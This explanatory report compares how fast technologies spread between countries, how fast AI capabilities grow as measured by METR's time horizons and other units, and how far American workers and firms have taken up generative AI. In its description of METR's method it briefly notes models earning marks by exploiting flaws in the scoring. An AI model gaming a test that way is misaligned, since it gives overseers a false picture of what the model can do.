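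In 2026 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. It applies much the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, and adds electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). The average lag is 41 years. The lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 60 years. It has fallen faster in developing economies than in advanced ones.

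According to the paper's summary, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match the paper's own estimates. The only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, took seven and two years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 average about 17 years, so the 15-year figure probably describes something close to that wider group.

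The table shows some of Fink and colleagues' estimates. The last column gives the average country's intensity of use as a percentage of that in advanced economies, adjusted for income.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag in years | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
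| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

### Arrival and intensity of use

New technologies now reach countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries use them, shown in the last column, has not narrowed in step. The Internet reached countries in an eighth of the time that the telephone took, but the average country still uses it less than half as intensively as advanced economies do. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found the same pattern in data on 25 technologies. Technologies were arriving in poor countries with less and less delay, but the gap in intensity of use was wider for new technologies than for old ones. On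 average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries did.

Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth and could account for about three quarters of that widening. In the nineteenth century, the gap grew mostly because technologies reached poor countries late, and in the twentieth, mostly because those countries used less of the technologies they already had.

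An earlier study, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in their use of a typical technology were about five times as large as their differences in income per person. The gaps in use closed by about 4% a year, which halves them in 17 years, and they closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This is consistent with the later finding, because late adopters can catch up for decades and still settle at a lower level of use.

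WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* presents digital technology as a turning point, after which the gap in intensity began to narrow. The evidence is thin because it rests on 2G, 3G and 4G, the only technologies in the working paper that date from after 1990, and the data for all three measure how many people live within reach of a signal. Someone without a phone who lives near a 4G mast counts as much as someone who uses a phone all day. Because the data are also adjusted for income, a poor country can score above 100% without covering a larger share of its people than a rich country does. For mobile phones and the Internet, where the data come closer to measuring actual use, the average country is still below half the level of advanced economies.

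Network coverage also still differs between regions. WIPO reports that only 12% of Africans lived within reach of a 5G network in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

Generative AI arrived faster than any other technology in WIPO's account. The telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. The US share of traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% a month later, and then to about 20%. By the middle of 2023, ChatGPT had around 500 million users a month. These figures cover arrival and the adoption rate, but Fink and colleagues did not estimate intensity of use for generative AI.

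### The record as a base rate

These averages come only from technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri started from a collection of 104 technologies and kept 25 major ones with data from both rich and poor countries, including data on the early years of their spread. Fink and colleagues kept that approach and added six more. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that stopped flying in 2003, could not have appeared in such a list. A forecaster might therefore use the averages to estimate that a new technology will take about 40 years to reach the average country if it spreads around the world, but not to estimate how likely it is to spread.

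The average also reflects old technologies. In WIPO's data, 53% of the observations concern inventions from before 1900, when news and machines travelled by ship. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates, and some of those for the most recent technologies are the weakest. For 2G, they kept 23 of 110 countries.

Recent lags may look shorter than they are, because countries that have not yet adopted a technology have no lag to count. With data up to 2023, the longest observable lag is 14 years for 4G but more than 180 years for steamships. This probably explains only a small part of the fall in lags. Even the slowest countries in the Internet sample had lags of about ten years, well below the longest that the data could have shown.

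Some of the fall also comes from deciding what counts as a new technology. The lag for mobile phones is 14 years, counted from a prototype in 1973, but the paper treats 2G, 3G and 4G as separate inventions and dates each from its commercial launch. It dates solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and the electric car from a General Motors prototype in 1973, although Americans were already driving electric cars around 1900. If generative AI were dated in the same way, from the first description of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017 or from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, its lag would be between two and five years. That is still very short, but similar to the lag for 4G.

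In WIPO's data, the shortest 10% of adoption lags are seven years or less and the longest 10% are 81 years or more, so the overall average describes few technologies well. Differences between technologies alone explain about 58% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explain only about 28%. Knowing the type of technology therefore helps more than knowing the country in predicting when it will arrive, and similar technologies provide a more useful base rate than the overall average.

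How fast a technology spreads depends heavily on how much new equipment it needs. Solar power took 56 years to arrive, longer than the telephone or electricity. Electric cars took 37 years even when counted from the 1973 prototype, nearly as long as the first cars had taken after 1885. Electric cars were expensive at first and needed charging stations. 4G needed new equipment too, but mobile operators were upgrading working networks and already had the masts, licences and customer accounts. ChatGPT needed even less from its users, who already had a browser and an Internet connection. OpenAI had to build or rent the computers, but it could serve nearly the whole world from a few data centres, whereas every country that wanted electricity needed its own power stations and wires.

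However, existing networks speed up only access to a new technology. They let an employee open ChatGPT on the day of its release, much as a wire from a dam let the Ponemah mill switch off its steam engines, but they do not reorganise the employer's work. Electrification is the closer precedent for that reorganisation, although firms may now need less time than the mill owners did. A steam-era factory could stay serviceable for decades, while companies replace most of their software within several years, and a new firm can start without any old software.

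Official approval can take as long as construction. WIPO puts the average time from discovery to approval for a genetically modified crop at 16.5 years, and farmers then have to find out whether the crop suits their soil and climate. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had simplified its approval process.

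## AI's rate of improvement compared with that of other technologies

An AI company can release a better model long before its customers change how they work, so improvement and adoption need separate comparisons. METR tracks how quickly AI models become able to complete longer tasks, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has estimated how quickly 1,757 other technologies improve. At METR's latest rate, a week of AI progress equals about 18 weeks of progress in a technology that improves by 12.5% a year. It amounts to a full year of progress in fewer than one in thirteen technologies.

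### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon because scores on AI tests are hard to relate to human work. When a model's score rises from 60% to 70%, for example, it is hard to tell what useful work the model can now do that it couldn't before. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

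METR's method, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

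Next, the model attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model earned the marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that describes the spread of a technology, but falling instead of rising. It can be written as

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is exactly 50%, whatever the value of β. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7. The curve predicts that it will succeed at 81% of 15-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which for this model is about 17 minutes.

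The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the models usually finish them several times faster. People often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. In METR's tests of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

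### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold rise each year, and had reached about an hour.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new collection. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Changing the tasks thus shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, though the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The new collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. By May the collection was too easy for the models, and METR warned that measurements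 above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours. As a rough check, going from one hour to 27 in the 20 months after March 2025 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

Progress clearly sped up after 2023, but the doubling-time estimates of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months don't show steady acceleration. The last is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January for models since 2024. For the years since 2023, METR's estimates range from about three months to about five and a half, depending on the tasks and the starting year.

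The way METR converts human time into difficulty may also exaggerate part of the speed-up. Its curve assumes that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks barely got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, so models passed through the easier range in the same years that the trend became steeper.

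### Acceleration at Anthropic

These figures cover public models, but AI companies also have stronger, unreleased ones. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out whether its own AI was speeding up its research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests into one score. Drawing also on surveys and about 15 interviews, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to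 October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

This compares AI with its own past. Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its 2024 or 2025 pace, so a week in late 2026 equals about two weeks then.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that the computing power used in training had not started to grow faster. It did not expect a shortage of ideas, data or computing power to stop progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information. Naam, however, points out that, on the public record, much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and a company catching up can move faster than the field as a whole. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that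 faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration.

Zvi Mowshowitz finds METR's conclusion unsurprising. He concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old speed, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

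Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The evidence for the 1.9 figure is therefore stronger than the evidence for its explanation.

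### Improvement rates for 1,757 technologies

Engineers have measured the performance of only about 30 technologies consistently enough, and for long enough, to calculate reliable improvement rates. Those technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates for the rest.

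Singh and colleagues began with about five million patents that the United States granted between 1976 and the middle of 2015. Patent offices file each invention under both an American and an international classification, and they treated patents that shared a class in both systems as one technology, or "domain". For example, the 20,575 patents in both the American class for internal combustion engines and the international class for piston engines became one domain. They discarded the pairing of image projectors with electrical switchboards because only two patents were in both classes, fewer than the nine expected by chance. They also dropped every group of fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains covering 97% of the patents.

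Then they measured how central each domain's patents were. Patents cite earlier patents, and the citations link them into a network. A patent is central if it lies on many of the paths between other patents, which suggests that many later inventions build on it. Singh and colleagues scored each patent from 0 to 1, after adjusting for its age and field, and used the score it had three years after it was granted. Earlier work on the 30 measured technologies had shown that those with more central patents improved faster, with a correlation of 0.8. From the same 30 they derived a formula:

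improvement rate = e^(6.217·X − 4.974) × a statistical correction

where X is the average centrality of the domain's patents. Leaving out the correction, a centrality of 0.4 gives a rate of 8% a year, 0.5 gives 15% and 0.6 gives 29%.

Most technologies improved slowly. The average rate was 19% a year, but more than 60% of the domains were below 12.5% and almost 83% were below 25%. Mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles improved most slowly, at 1.9%, followed by candles, hand tools and clothes hangers at around 3%. The management of computer networks improved fastest, at 228.8%, and all of the 20 fastest domains involved software. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, improved by 36.5% a year, and only 201 domains improved faster. The number of patents in a domain explained only about 2% of the variation in rates.

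These rates are predictions from 30 known cases, and an error of 0.05 in centrality changes an estimated rate by more than a third. The estimates for software are the hardest to check because hardly anyone has measured its performance over long periods. But the overall distribution resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found in cost data on about 53 technologies, so the general pattern, in which many technologies improve slowly and a few improve quickly, is more reliable than any single rate.

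The data also end in 2015, before generative AI, so AI has to be measured another way. A domain is also narrower than what people usually mean by a field. Pharmaceuticals improve at 7.1% a year on this measure, but this rate describes drugs as inventions, and a hospital's results also depend on its staff, equipment and how early patients come in.

### How many weeks a week is worth

Singh and colleagues assume that performance grows exponentially:

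performance after t years = performance now × e^(k·t)

where k is the improvement rate. A rate of 12.5% means k = 0.125, which compounds to a rise of 13.3% over a year. For AI, k follows from the doubling time, because performance doubles when e^(k·t) = 2. So k is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the doubling time in years. A doubling time of 3.6 months is 0.3 years, which gives k = 2.31, and a doubling time of seven months gives k = 1.19.

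In one week, AI improves by a factor of e^(k/52). In one year, the other technology improves by a factor of e^k, with its own k. The two are equal when

k of AI = 52 × k of the other technology

With a 3.6-month doubling time, a week of AI progress equals at least a year of progress in another technology only if that technology improves by about 4.4% a year or less (4.5% with annual compounding). Only 134 of the 1,757 domains improve by less than 5% a year, so the saying holds for fewer than 134. With the seven-month doubling time of March 2025, the limit is 2.3%, and only one domain, hair and wrinkle removal, improved more slowly than that.

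For other technologies, dividing AI's k by theirs gives the number of weeks of their progress that one week of AI is worth.

| Technology | Improvement rate a year | Weeks, if AI doubles every 7 months | Weeks, if AI doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and wrinkle removal | 1.9% | 63 | 122 |
| Candles | 2.8% | 42 | 83 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 17 | 33 |
| Electric motors and engines | 8.8% | 14 | 26 |
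| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 9 | 17 |
| Average of all domains | 19.2% | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated circuits | 36.5% | 3 | 6 |
| Computer network management | 228.8% | 0.5 | 1 |

A week of AI progress equals about 18 weeks, or roughly four months, of progress in a technology that improves by 12.5% a year. For a week to equal a full year of that technology's progress, AI time horizons would have to double every 39 days, or every 25 days to equal a year of progress in the average domain.

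A ratio of seven to one, as in "Internet time", is much easier to defend. At the 3.6-month doubling time, it holds for any technology that improves by less than 33% a year, which includes more than four fifths of the domains. If the patent estimates are right, software for managing computer networks (the last row of the table) improved for decades about as fast as AI is improving now. AI would then be among the fastest-improving kinds of software, but not uniquely fast.

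### How far the trend can be extrapolated

The table assumes that AI's current rate continues for at least a year. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) used historical cost data on 66 technologies to study how far such trends can be trusted. They treated each technology's cost as a random walk with a steady trend. On a logarithmic scale, the cost falls by the same average amount every year, plus or minus a random surprise that later years do not make up for.

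To test this, they went back to past dates, fitted the trend using only the data available by then, and compared their forecasts with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast is

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly surprise, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of years of data behind it. The first term under the root comes from the surprises that pile up along the way. The second comes from having estimated the trend itself from a limited record, and it dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. With three years of data, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is almost six times that of a one-year forecast, even on a logarithmic scale.

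The fast trend in AI is only about three years old. If the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours and it doubles every 3.6 months, in five years they will manage tasks that take a person 1,400 working years. If it doubles every seven months, they will manage tasks that take a person about five working years. METR measured both rates, and the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 270.

Farmer and Lafond's formula also assumes that the average rate stays the same, but it sometimes changes. In 1995 and 1996, American Internet traffic doubled every 3.7 months, almost exactly as fast as time horizons do now. By the end of the decade it was doubling about once a year.

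METR sees no sign yet of such a slowdown. In its 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the record much better than a straight line did. METR considers an S-curve a poor choice for now because its early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Singh and colleagues give a reason to expect exponential growth to last. The flattening that earlier researchers saw often affected only one company or component, while the technology as a whole kept improving as new designs took over. However, their finding describes steady rates measured over decades, and most of the technologies they studied improved far more slowly than AI.

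### Doubts about the human times

Critics have mostly attacked METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the measure. METR timed only about three people per task and recruited them through its own network. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. The recruits also lacked background knowledge that a company's own staff would have. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from its code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin adds that leaks into the models' training data could have raised the models' scores on up to two thirds of the tasks.

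METR concedes that its task times probably overstate how long an expert would need. It says people should think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

Its defenders reply that errors of this kind do not affect the doubling time. If every task really takes a tenth as long as METR believes, every model's horizon is a tenth as long, but the doubling time is the same, and the comparison with other technologies depends only on the doubling time.

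The reply holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. Witkin thinks the error grows with task length, because an outsider to a specialty loses more time on a long task than on a short one. If, for example, METR's times are twice as long as they should be for one-hour tasks and ten times as long for 27-hour tasks, then the best horizon rose from half an hour to 2.7 hours, a 5.4-fold gain instead of a 27-fold one. Over the same 20 months, that is a doubling every eight months, and a week of AI progress would equal about eight weeks of progress in a technology that improves by 12.5% a year.

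Witkin also notes that METR's published margins of error leave out the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A data analyst who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026) included it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for the small number of attempts, counting the failed ones that METR had ignored, and varying the times of tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

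This is good evidence for the doubling time, but the public data are not enough to settle every objection. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, its times for long tasks are too short and the horizon has grown faster than METR reports, the opposite of what Witkin suspects. Timing more specialists on tasks of a day or longer would answer both objections.

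### The choice of unit

Even perfect measurements of how long tasks take people would not settle the harder question of whether doubling the task length means doubling the performance. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no proper scale. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but one more point on an AI test may reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

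This matters for the 52-to-1 calculation because a change of scale can change the growth rate. Multiplying every measurement by ten does not affect k, but taking the square root of every measurement halves it. If the value of a model grew with the square root of the task length, making a model with a four-hour horizon worth twice as much as one with a one-hour horizon, the 18 weeks would become nine. Nobody knows the right exponent, and it probably differs between kinds of work.

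The ECI shows how a measured rate of improvement depends on the unit. Epoch set the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On that scale, the index grew by about 13% a year, no faster than batteries improved. If Epoch had set the two scores at 30 and 50, the same progress would have been a growth rate of 45%. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that conversion, the 20-point gain is four doublings in less than 14 months, a rate of about 245% a year. Depending on the unit, a week of AI progress in that period therefore equaled about one, nearly four or about 20 weeks of progress in a technology improving by 12.5% a year.

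It may be fairer to measure what AI needs to reach a given result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. That gives an exponential improvement rate of k = 1.79 a year, which doubles efficiency every 4.6 months. At that rate, a week of AI progress equals about 14 weeks of progress in a technology that improves by 12.5% a year. It equals a full year only for technologies that improve by less than 3.4% a year.

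This unit resembles those that Singh and colleagues used for other technologies, which relate performance to a resource, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Time horizons do not take cost into account. A company that spends ten times as much on training may get a model with a longer horizon even if its methods are no better, just as a plane can fly further with a larger fuel tank. The sixfold figure, however, leaves out cheaper chips, and savings in computing power cannot measure the importance of abilities that no earlier model had at any price.

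None of these units measures how useful the models are. Like Naam, METR considers its tasks tidier than most jobs. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. In another METR experiment, the people in charge of software projects reviewed code changes that had passed an automatic test and would have rejected about half of them.

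The November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding them for right answers, which works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result at once. Training models this way to choose a research direction is much harder, because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

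Progress on real work is still fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But a high ECI score does not guarantee good work in an actual job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's own staff do. In that November 2026 test, none of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

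## How fast people and firms have taken up generative AI

The length of task that AI models can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, but the use of generative AI has grown much more slowly. In the spring of 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, up from 52% a year earlier, and only about 6% of working hours involved its use. Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a fifth to nine tenths, depending on which firms respond and what they are asked.

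### People

The 62% figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which three economists run online every quarter. It appears in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, an overview of surveys that the lab last updated in November 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis publishes the survey's results in its FRED database as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series that starts at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024.

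In the 21 months from ChatGPT's release to August 2024, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from almost zero to 45%. In the next 21 months, it rose by only 17 percentage points, or about ten points a year, even though the models improved faster.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. Its survey reused the questions the US government began asking in 1984 about computer use at work and at home, replacing computers with generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT. As with radio and the Internet, a different start date would give a different result. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In late 2024, two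 years after ChatGPT, about 27% used generative AI. When use at home is included, AI spread faster than either the PC or the Internet.

AI's lead over the PC at work has grown since then. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) estimates that 45% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Computers took about twelve years to reach a similar share, 46% in 1993. By this comparison, AI has spread at work three to four times as fast as the PC. Equipment probably explains much of the difference, since an employer in 1981 had to buy each worker a machine that cost well over a thousand dollars.

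The survey's respondents come from a commercial online panel, and people who join such panels probably use more software than average. Weighting the answers by age, education and occupation does not fully remove that bias. Bick and his colleagues found similar rates in a second online panel, which may share the bias, and in studies of ChatGPT that include people without Internet access. Their 2024 paper put overall use at 39% late that year, but the current series gives 45 to 46% for the same months, so it is safest to compare only figures from the same version.

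Other surveys of workers give similar levels but do not all show growth. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, half said they used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that use fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% that September, which Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites as a sign of weak demand. A drop that large in three months is more likely to come from the sample than from millions of people giving up the technology.

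Worldwide figures are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but it also ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. If only 23 countries are above 28.3%, and most of them are rich, the world as a whole can hardly be at 53%, so the two figures almost certainly come from different measures.

### Firms

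The official source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 1.2 million businesses, each once every 12 weeks for a year. Only about 10% responded in the winter of 2025–26, but that was still 117,000 businesses, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 19.8% for the two weeks to 3 May 2026. A later analysis of the same survey by the office-rental company WeWork found 21.7% in July, up from 17.7% in January, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

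In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, but fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer did. The share of firms using AI was about 40% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% in retail.

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with Census figures six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

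The consultancy McKinsey reports a much higher figure. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and found that 89% of their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, one point more than in 2025. Of the organisations using AI, 22% were experimenting, 34% were running pilots and 44% were extending it across the business. A separate McKinsey Global Institute report puts the share past the pilot stage at 46%, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. By either estimate, most of these organisations were still experimenting or running pilots.

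### Why surveys of firms disagree

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then began asking whether a business had used AI in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured rate of AI use immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, although firms had hardly changed what they were doing.

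Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the jump caused by the new question was largest in manufacturing, where the rate rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services. Comparing a 2026 figure with one from 2024 therefore overstates the growth in users, especially in manufacturing. The old series is still useful by itself, and it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

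Even the Census Bureau's new question may miss some firms that use AI. European statisticians ask firms about each of eight AI technologies, and five times as many firms report using AI for some purpose as report using it in production. At the same ratio, about 34% of American firms would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share the bureau found with its new question at the end of the year. A list probably reminds people of uses they wouldn't think of when asked a general question.

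The results also depend on whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its staff. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Counting every firm once therefore mostly measures AI use among very small businesses, while weighting by employment gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls senior executives and weights their answers by employment, put AI use at 78% in November 2025, when the Census figure was about 18%. Census Bureau data suggest that weighting explains less than a quarter of the gap, although Allen thinks the biggest reason is differences in which firms the surveys sample and how they count them. When Bonney and her colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from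 18% to 32%. The other 46 points must come from the questions, from who replies, and from what executives know or want to report. Allen suggests that senior managers now feel pressure to show that they are using AI.

Surveys by private companies often use unrepresentative samples. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found 86% of small businesses used AI, but it had surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for entrepreneurs, and only 15% of them had fully built AI into their core operations. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) finds that 46.6% of businesses pay for AI. It uses payment records, which are better evidence than a manager's memory, but the businesses are customers of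 Ramp, which sells expense-management software, and they are probably quicker than most to buy software.

Employees may also use AI without telling anyone. In the Census data, workers used generative AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said they used AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which 19% of small-business workers said colleagues trying out tools had driven adoption, and 11% said the organisation had. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives now report more AI use than workers do. Ignorance may matter more in the Census survey, where 10 to 11% of respondents answered that they did not know.

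### How much people use it

Daily use is much less common than weekly use. Nearly 90% of the people who use generative AI do so every week, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but only a quarter use it every day. In November 2025, 12% of American workers used it daily at work. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24% of those who used AI at work had used it every day in the past week, and 30% had not used it that week.

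Hours of use measure adoption better than days of use, because someone who asks ChatGPT one question each morning counts as a daily user. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The time people believed it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of working hours. For an average worker on a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved.

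People reported saving about 23 minutes for each hour of work with AI in 2024 and 21 minutes in 2026, although the models became far more capable in between. One likely reason is that the people who started using AI later had less experience or less suitable work. People may also have begun to use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have done, which saves no time even if the results are valuable. The figures are workers' own guesses, so a small change means little, but a doubling would probably have shown up.

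To find out which tasks people use AI for, Bick and his colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they regularly did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none was above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

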